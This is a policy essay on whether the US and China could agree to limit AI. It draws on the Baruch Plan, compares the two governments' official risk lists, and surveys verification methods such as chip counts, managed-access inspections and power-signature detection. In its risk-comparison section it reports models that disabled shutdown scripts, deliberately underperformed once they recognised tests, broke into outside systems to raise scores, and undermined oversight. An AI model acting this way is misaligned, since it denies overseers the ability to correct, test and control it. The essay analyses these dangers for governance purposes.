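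The American proposal began as a report for the State Department in March 1946. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, led the committee responsible for it. David Lilienthal chaired the panel of advisers, which included Robert Oppenheimer, the former head of the laboratory that designed the bomb. The panel concluded that inspectors alone could not police national atomic industries, because the same materials and plants served peaceful and military purposes. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. If a government seized a plant on its territory, other countries would know in time to respond.

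Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept its proposal for international ownership and added punishment for violations. He said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", so the five permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto over penalties for atomic violations. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

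Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A treaty would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons, and governments would destroy all existing bombs within three months of its taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and committees would work out international controls later. The Security Council veto would remain. In July the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll, and Gromyko rejected the American plan. In December the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, conceded that the veto need not apply to the inspectors' daily work, but Moscow insisted on keeping it for decisions on punishment.

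Baruch insisted on a vote before the Commission's membership changed at the new year. On 30 December ten members voted for his plan, including China, then governed by the Nationalists, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Commission could only send its recommendation to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union vetoed it in June 1948. The General Assembly endorsed the plan that November by 40 votes to 6, to no effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

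### Sovereignty and the American head start

Moscow objected to ownership and inspection because it wanted to protect its sovereignty. Foreign officials would have searched Soviet territory for uranium, run Soviet plants and decided how many the country could have. Stalin's government kept even ordinary economic statistics secret. The dispute over the veto arose from a similar concern. The Soviet Union expected to lose most votes in the early United Nations, so without a veto it would have had to trust a majority friendly to Washington.

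The dispute over the order of the steps came from the American head start. Under Baruch's plan, other countries would have opened their territory and revealed their uranium while the United States still had its bombs, with no fixed date for giving them up. Even after giving them up, American scientists would have kept the knowledge to make more, which Soviet scientists would have promised never to acquire. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. Gromyko's proposal shifted the risk to the Americans, who would have disarmed before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme.

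In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, and its first reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the Commission voted on the Baruch Plan. Better drafting probably could not have saved the plan. Acheson thought the clause on the veto was pointless because only war could punish a great power that broke the agreement, whatever the voting rules. He was probably right, but even without the clause, the plan would have left the Soviet Union permanently without a bomb. The American head start looks like the deeper cause of the plan's failure. In 1947 Moscow offered to allow periodic inspections of its atomic plants, but it never stopped work on its own weapon.

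### How far the comparison holds for AI

Scher and colleagues in effect remove the provisions that Moscow objected to most. Their draft leaves chips in national hands, under monitoring, and lets the United States and China keep a veto. Their council could therefore do little if either country broke the agreement. The other would have to act alone, much as Acheson expected in 1946, so the agreement's value would depend largely on how much warning it gave. Scher and colleagues concede that the warning could be short, because a government that kept its chips could restart large training runs quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, restarting might take a decade or more, but few companies or governments would accept that loss.

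America's head start is a smaller obstacle than it was in 1946. China already builds frontier models, so equal limits would not keep its engineers from learning something Americans already know. The American advantage in chips is larger, and Amodei's proposal would preserve it. In this respect his milder plan is closer to Baruch's than the stricter draft is, because the follower would be asked to cooperate while the leader kept the means of staying ahead.

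Like uranium, advanced chips are physical, expensive and hard to obtain. In some ways they are easier to control. Belfield notes that each of the goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. But unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, the computing needed for a given AI ability may be falling by two-thirds every year. A chip limit that is safe today would then have to become stricter, and it might eventually cover ordinary computers.

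The danger from AI also differs from that of nuclear weapons. In 1946 everyone knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, and agreement on the danger still did not produce a treaty. Nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, so the case for limits has to rest on argument and on much smaller accidents. However, a leader who feared losing control of a secret AI system would have less reason to cheat than Stalin, who could expect a secret bomb to strengthen the Soviet Union.

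Some supporters respond to the failure of Baruch's plan in 1946 by proposing to introduce the limits gradually. Belfield would start with national rules for large training runs, then add an international agency to check them, and finally let only countries that passed its checks import advanced chips, an idea borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Access to chips would give governments something in return for inspection, which Baruch's plan hardly did for the Soviet Union. But the import rule would build on American export controls, so Beijing would probably see it as the same restriction with inspections added. China will also need foreign chips less as its own improve.

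Supporters of stricter limits can also point out that the world survived the failure of the Baruch Plan because governments kept control of their bombs and could deter one another from using them. Neither Washington nor Beijing could deter an escaped AI system by threatening to retaliate.

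## Do the two governments fear the same dangers?

All four views depend on how far the two countries share the danger from AI. If Washington mainly fears a Chinese lead, an agreement on safety would offer it little. If both governments fear losing control of their own systems, even strict limits might benefit both. Each has published enough about the dangers it sees for us to compare them, though neither always acts on the dangers it lists.

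### The official lists

The most detailed Chinese list of AI dangers is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. TC260 drew it up under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and released it on 14 September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The United States has no single equivalent. The closest is the AI Action Plan of 2025, which officials supplemented in 2026 with statements around the summits.

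| Danger | United States | China | Is it shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors | Cyberattacks and biological weapons; Bessent's main concern in May | Unskilled attackers who use AI for complex cyberattacks | Largely |
| Loss of control | Research on control, but official doubt about extreme scenarios | Models that resist shutdown, deceive testers or break out | Partly |
| Military error | AI that acts without a human in major operations | AI that decides on nuclear use; little detail beyond that | On nuclear use; otherwise unclear |
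| Threats to political stability | Chinese models that spread Communist Party views | Illegal content, ideological threats, "cognitive warfare" | No |
| Falling behind the rival | Loss of American dominance | Export controls that cut off chips and software | No |

The lists are most alike on misuse. The Action Plan directs federal testers to examine whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. TC260 warns that an attacker can now mount a complex cyberattack by giving an AI instructions in ordinary language. In March 2026, Tsinghua's CISS devoted a report to misuse by non-state actors, after discussing the subject with Brookings in Munich.

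The Chinese document is now more explicit than the American one about loss of control. TC260 describes models that disabled their shutdown script, models that deliberately performed worse once they recognised a test, and models that broke into real outside systems to raise their scores. In the preface, it warns that AI has begun to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control. This concern has grown quickly. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already noted it in version 2.0 of the Framework, along with worry about the abuse of open models and the Party's constant attention to "information content".

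The two governments' fears conflict over political content. China would see a chatbot that freely criticised the Communist Party as a danger, while the US would see that as a sign of good design. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, notes that China's new Framework covers illegal information that endangers ideological security, as well as cognitive warfare, meaning efforts to manipulate what a population believes. The US Action Plan calls for the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for Party talking points and censorship, and to remove references to misinformation from the government's guide to AI risks.

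Each government also regards the other's protective measures as a danger. TC260 lists export controls by "individual countries" among AI's inherent safety risks, in the same chapter as false outputs and poisoned training data. In September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, named "technological hegemony" as one of five main AI dangers, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. Under that heading she included misleading test reports that discredit other countries' models. When Chinese officials agree to discuss "AI risks", they may therefore expect to discuss chips, which Washington regards as a separate subject.

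The two governments' fears of military error are hard to compare because both say little about them in public. The Framework is a civilian document. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference with contributions from many Chinese companies, acknowledges the dangers of military AI but leaves them out of its assessment.

A list also does not show which dangers matter most to a government. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. That ranking predates the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside systems. But in November the World Internet Conference still put misuse, false information and failures of critical systems ahead of catastrophic risks, whose causes it considers insufficiently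 understood. Kratsios dismissed existential risk as a fixation. Officials and advisers in both countries may therefore agree that the most extreme danger can wait, but such agreement does not help those who want binding limits.

### What the policy documents had in common

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) systematically compared 44 regulations, standards, company papers and similar texts that they had collected in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its own public.

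Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents line by line and marked 430 passages about risks or ways of governing AI, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University database. Two of them independently graded the overlap on each subject, then settled their disagreements by discussion. A "strong" grade meant nearly all the material agreed, "moderate" meant partial agreement with clear differences, and "weak" meant most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

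The overlap was graded strong on only two risks: systems that give users too little information about how they work, and unreliable systems. It was moderate on five, including weak cybersecurity, bias and "dangerous capabilities", a category that covers weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control. It was weak on privacy. The two sides agreed less on how to govern AI. They shared an interest in using AI to improve safety and in consulting companies and experts, and partly agreed on testing, licensing and outside audits. The overlap was weak on liability, risk assessment and information disclosure.

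The strong results are only limited reassurance, because an unreliable chatbot in one country does not endanger people in the other. Dangers that cross borders received only a moderate grade because the two sides assess them differently. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography, so its testers were checking whether a model would produce forbidden text. President Biden's executive order on AI was concerned with whether a model made a weapon easier to build than the internet already did. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to name a poison and still fail the American one by helping a chemist solve a production problem. The weak grade for disclosure also matters because the incident channel requires disclosure.

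The study has two limits as a guide to 2026. Siddiqui and colleagues did not formally measure how consistently different readers applied the categories, so another team might grade some subjects differently. The larger problem is that 161 of the 189 American passages came from the federal executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025, as Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge. Since then, the two governments have moved in opposite directions on loss of control, which American documents discussed far more than Chinese ones in 2024. TC260 has written about it at length, while Washington has dropped much of the policy in which it expressed that concern. The overlap may still be as large as it was.

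### What each state requires of its own developers

A government that fears a danger is likely to act on it at home, whether or not a rival is watching. Domestic rules are therefore better evidence of what a government fears than summit statements are. But they are imperfect evidence, because officials who fear an accident may still choose not to regulate if they fear losing the AI race more.

China has required more testing by law, but mostly of the content a model produces. The security assessments that public chatbots must pass grew out of rules on online content. Siddiqui and colleagues report that TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft of its safety standard and removed the reference from a later draft. The Framework is not binding, as Mark (2024) pointed out about its first version in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. Geopolitechs' *China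 Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a regulator that has avoided rushing into new binding law and keeps its influence by updating the Framework every year.

Chinese officials admit that testing is incomplete. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the internet regulator, said that China urgently needs regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden flaws in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. An official at a state research academy described a system in which companies test themselves, outside bodies check the results and regulators make spot checks.

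AI agents are the exception to this emphasis on content. In May 2026 three Chinese government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents and told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. They also said users should keep the final decision. A mandatory national standard is in preparation. If it requires developers to test for escape and deception, it will be the best evidence yet that Beijing takes the risk of loss of control seriously in Chinese systems as well as American ones.

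American developers do more of the relevant testing, mostly because they choose to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test whether their models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, under policies they wrote themselves. Biden's order had required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government, but that requirement ended when the order was revoked. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American proposal of November 2026, objects that companies "are deciding for themselves which models are dangerous". It calls for a government scale of hazards, covering loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and for independent examiners working inside the companies.

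Incident reporting is patchy in both countries. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. A break-in to an outside network by a model would probably count, but an attempt that engineers stopped in time might not. California, under a law that took effect in January 2026, gives the largest developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law covers some failures of control that a cybersecurity rule would miss, but it is only one state's law. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 other countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably settled arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

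Limits on release best show how seriously a government takes a danger, because they burden its own industry. TC260 recognises that users can strip the safeguards from an open model and that nobody can then repair every copy. Beijing nevertheless encourages companies to publish their models, and the Framework makes promoting innovation the first priority. Washington limited Mythos 5 to approved American users, but a government that cared only about keeping a powerful tool from its rivals would do the same. Neither government has yet kept a leading domestic model off its own market for fear that it might escape control, so there is no clear case in which that fear outweighed the wish to stay ahead.

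### Science that both sides help to write

Officials who distrust a rival's warnings may still believe a finding that their own scientists helped reach. Three international assessments now contain such findings, although the American government has avoided close involvement with all three.

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which was led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026. China backed it, but the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to. The experts found that test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that for most risks there is little data on how often AI causes harm or how severe the harm is, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).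 They thought AI progress could plausibly either plateau or accelerate dramatically by 2030. Officials who doubt the danger and officials who fear it could both cite these findings, so the report narrows the dispute less than its list of signatories might suggest.

The UN's scientific panel has 40 members, including two from China and two from the United States, who serve as individuals. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. American scientists therefore contributed to the panel's preliminary report in July without their government's support. Because the administration opposed the panel's creation, it is unlikely to treat the findings as common ground.

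The 2026 Singapore Consensus brings the two countries' companies closest together. It lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group from China. The steering committee included Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Xue Lan from China. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry, took part, as did British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. No American government body appears on the list.

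Bengio and colleagues agreed on research priorities, not policies. They say models that recognise tests or undermine oversight are already a major obstacle to safety testing and an early warning of loss of control, and they want clear red lines for such behaviour. They estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, and call the misuse of open models a shared international concern.

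Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua met other scientists in London in April 2026 and signed a statement on AI misuse. They warned that, on current trends, non-state actors with limited skills could have some of the cyberattack methods of governments within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). If that happens, both governments will find it harder to call the danger speculative.

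Brian Tse runs the research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore and sat on the Singapore steering committee. He told Outlook India that experts in the two countries "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over how to frame and rank them. The assessments support his view. But scientists who attend such meetings are probably more worried than officials who do not, and governments rank dangers partly by who would be hurt.

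### Who would suffer more

Two governments can face the same danger and still each be tempted to leave it alone. Suppose officials in each capital expect a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks to cost their own country $100 billion and the rival $300 billion, though they cannot both be right. An official who cares only about losses at home would spend a lot to prevent the attacks. One who cares about his country's power relative to the rival's might conclude that the attacks would increase it, and would spend much less. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the risk is shared in the sense that matters for an agreement.

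Both governments have grounds for such a belief. Bessent expects the American lead to protect American networks, and Chinese officials can point to the state's tight control over its own networks and companies. Each also tends to describe the rival's AI as the source of the danger. In July 2026 China's national vulnerability database warned of a "backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI*. Anthropic had acknowledged adding tracking code to catch companies that copied its models. A Chinese expert called this "blatant targeting of China". Even when such a dispute is about a real flaw, it gives neither side a reason to protect the other.

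Some dangers are more clearly shared than others. An engineered virus would cross borders, as Covid-19 did, however much the two health systems differ. An AI system that had escaped all control would have no obvious reason to spare the country that built it. Cyberattacks are harder to classify, because the damage depends on which software a country uses and how quickly its engineers can repair it.

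Testers in both countries could get better evidence on cyberattacks by running the same open model against copies of widely used hospital and banking software, then comparing how much it broke and how long repairs took. If the results were similar, neither government could easily assume that the other would bear most of the damage.

Officials' choices could show what they privately expect, though no experiment can. Suppose Beijing's agent standard delayed a leading Chinese model because the model had deceived its testers, or Washington withheld an American model from American customers for the same reason. Either government would be giving its rival an advantage to avoid a danger at home. It would be unlikely to do that if it thought the rival had more to fear.

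## Can a promise be checked without exposing national secrets?

Even if both governments feared the same danger, each would want proof of the other's restraint. Sacks opposes limits on AI because the United States "can't verify" what China does, while Cai Cuihong would refuse foreign auditors who asked for the weights and training data of Chinese models. The two objections are related because an inspector who sees enough to catch a violation may also see enough to copy the technology.

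Washington and Beijing have faced this problem before, over hacking, climate change and weapons. Some agreements relied on monitoring from outside the other country, some on the country's own reports, and a few gave inspectors the right to enter its buildings. Greater access could reveal more about violations, but governments resisted it more.

### Watching from outside: the cyber pledge of 2015

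On 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington, President Obama announced an understanding on hackers who steal business secrets. He had told Xi that the hacking of American companies "has to stop", according to the American Presidency Project's transcript. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies or industries a competitive advantage, according to that day's White House fact sheet, quoted in Conventus Law (2015).

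The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. A Chinese agency could steal the plans of a fighter aircraft for the air force without breaking the pledge, but would break it by passing the same plans to an airliner manufacturer. To prove a violation, an accuser had to identify the hackers, show that the government knew, and establish what the hackers meant to do with the files.

The 2015 understanding on cyber theft gave neither country a right to inspect anything. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*, the two governments promised "timely responses" to each other's requests for help with malicious hacking and planned to review those responses in a senior dialogue twice a year. Spetalnick and Martina (2015) reported in *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* that Obama also threatened sanctions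 against Chinese hackers who persisted.

Private companies did much of the checking, because they could see break-ins on their customers' networks. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups it believed to be based in China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. Its count covered 262 break-ins by 72 groups since early 2013. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye linked it to several earlier events, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and American criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. The pledge may have helped to keep the number low, but the count cannot separate its effect from those of the earlier events. The count also includes only the break-ins that FireEye noticed, so some of the fall could reflect hackers getting better at hiding.

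In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was violating the 2015 agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing data from more than 45 technology companies and accused them of working with the Ministry of State Security. The Justice Department said the alleged theft broke the agreement. China denied the accusations, and no court has tested the charges because the men are not in American custody.

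Checking the pledge from outside exposed no secrets to the other government, but it left the two sides arguing about whether the pledge had ever worked. A similar pledge on AI would be even harder to check this way. A company whose files are stolen may find traces on its own network, but a secret training run leaves none on anyone else's.

### Reporting under review: Copenhagen and Paris

At the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009, the United States wanted other countries to verify what China was doing to limit its emissions. China had offered to cut the carbon dioxide it emitted per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 percent by 2020. It would publish its results, but it refused international verification of measures it paid for itself, calling the demand an infringement of its sovereignty. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton then made American support for a fund of $100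 billion a year for poorer countries conditional on a deal on transparency. President Obama told the conference that an agreement without shared information would be "a hollow victory".

On the last evening, Obama joined a meeting between Premier Wen Jiabao and the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa, and they settled on a compromise. Developing countries would report their actions every two years, with "international consultations and analysis" under "clearly defined guidelines that will ensure that national sovereignty is respected". The change from "verification" to "consultations and analysis" mattered a great deal to Beijing, because foreign experts could read a Chinese report and ask questions about it but could not visit China to check it.

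The Paris Agreement of 2015 extended this method to every member. Under Article 13, each country must regularly report its emissions and its progress towards its own target, and a team of experts reviews the report. The review must be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and "respectful of national sovereignty". Reviewers can point out missing data, but they cannot penalise a country or rule that its target is too low. The United States and China submitted their first reports under these rules by the deadline at the end of 2024, although the United States left the agreement in January 2026.

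Reports are reliable only if their figures are accurate. In 2015 China revised its energy statistics and disclosed that in some years it had burned up to 17 percent more coal than it had reported. Its own statisticians, rather than a foreign reviewer, found the error. Outsiders can at least compare reported emissions with satellite measurements and trade records.

For AI, an equivalent system would have each government report its large data centres, its biggest training runs and the safety tests it required, and then answer questions from foreign experts. Neither would have to admit an inspector or disclose a model. The answers would be hard to check at first, but they would still have some value because a defector, a leaked document or an inspector could later show that a specific claim was false, which can't be done with a vague assurance.

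### Entry under managed access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, including a military base or a private factory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspection. Its team may not include citizens of the requesting or inspected country, but the requesting country may send an observer. The OPCW's executive council can stop a frivolous or abusive request only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

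The timetable below follows the treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the host which site the team will inspect |
| Arrival in the country | The team presents its mandate |
| Within 12 hours of arrival | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
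| Within 24 hours | The host accepts the proposed perimeter or offers another |
| Within 36 hours | The host brings the team to the perimeter, agreed or not |
| Within 108 hours | The host gives access inside the perimeter |

The 108 hours consist of 36 hours for transport and up to 72 hours of bargaining at the site. If the two sides cannot agree on the boundary, the host's applies, but it must enclose the whole area the accuser named. Meanwhile, the inspectors can search departing lorries and take air and soil samples around the edge. Once inside, they have 84 hours unless the host agrees to more.

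Under a procedure known as managed access, the host and the inspectors decide together how much the inspectors may see. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit the inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose. It may also restrict chemical analysis to testing whether a listed chemical is present, to keep a company's other products secret. In exchange, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that anything it hides has nothing to do with the accusation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

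This is probably the best model for AI inspections, because it assumes that the host has legitimate secrets and still requires an answer. An inspector could count the chips in a hall with the screens blank, and use a sealed computer to check whether a training log matched the declared one.

The timetable would suit chips better than software. Thirty-two thousand H100 chips, in servers that hold eight each, weigh about 500 tonnes, and the host could hardly get them past the inspectors at the gate. But an engineer can delete a log, or copy a model to another city over a cable, in far less than 108 hours. Deleted data may also leave no trace, while chemical residues on walls and pipes can survive a hurried cleaning. Inspectors of AI would therefore depend heavily on records sealed before the accusation.

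### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

No government is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years. The United States has accused Russia, Iran and Syria of breaking the convention without using the procedure against any of them. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) discusses the option of using it after a gas attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, and describes the procedure as untested. The OPCW instead sent a fact-finding mission with the Syrian government's consent. Its inspectors first reached a site in Douma two weeks after the attack.

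An accuser has good reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. It must name the site and supply the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal a spy or an intercepted message. If the team finds nothing, the accused government can claim that the OPCW has cleared it, even if it moved the chemicals in time. The accused government may also retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's own secret sites. The right to inspect may deter some violations even if no one uses it, since a government that plans to cheat has to prepare for a visit. But after so long without a request, that government may reasonably expect never to be inspected.

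American law has weakened the procedure further. A 1998 statute lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country, according to govinfo, the US government's publishing site. The treaty lets a host country restrict what inspectors see to protect national security, but gives it no right to turn them away. The Senate also insisted that samples taken in the United States be analyzed there. American officials would probably call inspections in China worthless if Chinese law contained the same exceptions, and they should expect Beijing to view the American exceptions the same way.

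### The search of the *Yinhe*

The Chinese still remember when the United States forced an inspection on them that found nothing. In the summer of 1993, American officials said they had intelligence that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for mustard gas and nerve agents to Iran. President Jiang Zemin gave his personal assurance that it was not. American ships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe*, ports in the region refused to let it dock, and it waited at sea for about three weeks.

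China finally agreed to a search in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi officials conducted it with American technical advisers present, and on 4 September representatives of the three countries signed a statement that the chemicals were not on board. Beijing demanded an apology and compensation. Washington refused because it had acted in good faith on intelligence it believed was reliable.

Officials from a third country opened the containers in front of both sides, and both accepted the result. The search also showed that a false accusation can do great harm to the accused and little to the accuser. An AI agreement will produce false alarms too, since its sensors and spies will make mistakes. Beijing would find inspections easier to accept if a mistaken accuser had to compensate the data centre for lost time, which the United States did not do for the ship.

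### The rejected protocol on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments began to understand the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. From 1995, members negotiated a protocol under which countries would declare their most relevant laboratories, receive occasional visits and face investigations on request.

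In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft protocol. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would "put national security and confidential business information at risk". His argument was reasonable, because operators can make vaccine in a fermenter one week, clean it, and make anthrax the next. Inspectors might therefore miss a weapon while learning a drug company's methods. Supporters replied that regular visits would at least make cheating more difficult and expensive. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, including a test of a copied Soviet germ bomb. The US government considered these projects legal, but inspectors might have asked to see them.

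The negotiations collapsed that year, and the convention still has no inspectors. AI shares some of the features that defeated the protocol. Private companies that depend on trade secrets do much of the work, the same equipment serves harmless and dangerous purposes, and a small team can do important research. However, training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are easier for an inspector to count than anything in biology.

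### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed the methods the United States and China could use to check each other's AI work. They estimated how long each method would take to design and put in place if governments wanted it as urgently as the United States wanted security after the September 2001 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, interviewed 18 experts and described six largely separate ways of checking, three of which rely on people instead of equipment. The table combines the main methods from both surveys.

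| Method | What the checker learns | Time needed | How a government could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and physical counts | Number, type and location of chips | Under a year | Keep undeclared chips elsewhere |
| Records of computation, partly re-run | Whether declared work took place | 1–5 years | Leave work out of the records |
| Power and data-traffic sensors | Signs of training | 1–3 years | Disguise the signal |
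| Sealed device beside each chip | Whether the chip obeyed set rules | 2–5 years | Plant a flaw in the device |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites, plans and research | Largely ready | Use a small, loyal staff |

Counting chips starts with each government declaring its data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors then visit to compare serial numbers, and cameras record any chips that later enter or leave. This method doesn't require access to models or code, but it reveals a country's total computing power and where that power is located, which military planners would rather hide.

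Inspectors would also have to find chips that nobody declared. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate how large a data centre must be for outsiders to detect it. A site with about 10,000 H100s draws 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out on satellite images. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same coolers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. One image-recognition system they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Their estimate depends on this single study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

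Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could be fully confident that a government wasn't hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site near the upper end would be difficult to hide. Public records identify the companies that own nearly 16 million of the world's about 20 million advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. New chips are much easier to track because so few companies make them.

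*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes testing location checks, video tours and site visits on chips that American companies sell abroad, partly as practice for a later AI agreement. One check, less invasive than a visit, measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place, which gives a maximum distance between the two. But a trial on American exports would examine only foreign buyers' chips, and Beijing would see it as enforcement of export controls that it considers illegitimate.

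### Checking what the chips are doing

A count shows only a data centre's capacity. To show how the centre was used, its operator can keep a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. A checker chooses a few intervals at random, and a separate data centre repeats the calculations from one saved copy to the next. If the results match, the declared work probably took place. The developer also has to prove that the starting weights were random, because otherwise it could split one large run into several smaller ones and declare each as new.

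This method could answer almost any question about a model, so it puts the most valuable secrets at risk. The code and weights have to enter the separate data centre, and both governments must believe that only the agreed answer leaves it. Scher and Thiergart think building a data centre that both governments trust could take one to six years.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a data centre's operator to keep its data until a checker asks to examine part of it. A device on the cables into and out of the data centre calculates fingerprints of all the traffic. Each fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data itself. The checker receives only the fingerprints, and the operator must later produce the data that matches any fingerprint the checker chooses,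 for examination in a sealed facility. Optical splitters let the operator see everything the device sends to the checker and confirm that it sends only fingerprints.

The checker would need to examine only a sample of the records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand was false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding a false one, however large the data centre was. The device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out through the monitored cables, but it would not stop the training itself. The researchers have designed the device but not built it, and they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

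Measuring electricity use could help a checker detect AI training without seeing any code. When thousands of chips train one model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating at high power and exchanging results at lower power. A chatbot answering many users has no such steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which a meter on a whole data centre's supply detected at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide. The best disguise found, which varied the amount of work in each cycle, hid the run in up to 73 percent of five-minute readings, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model.

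Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by AI chips for 23.4 hours. His method detected all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among periods of permitted work, usually within seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, separate sensors on 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to compare many readings before acting on any. The method also has to learn what permitted work looks like from a recording. An operator who trained a model during that recording could make the sensor ignore later training, and nothing would show that the recording was bad.

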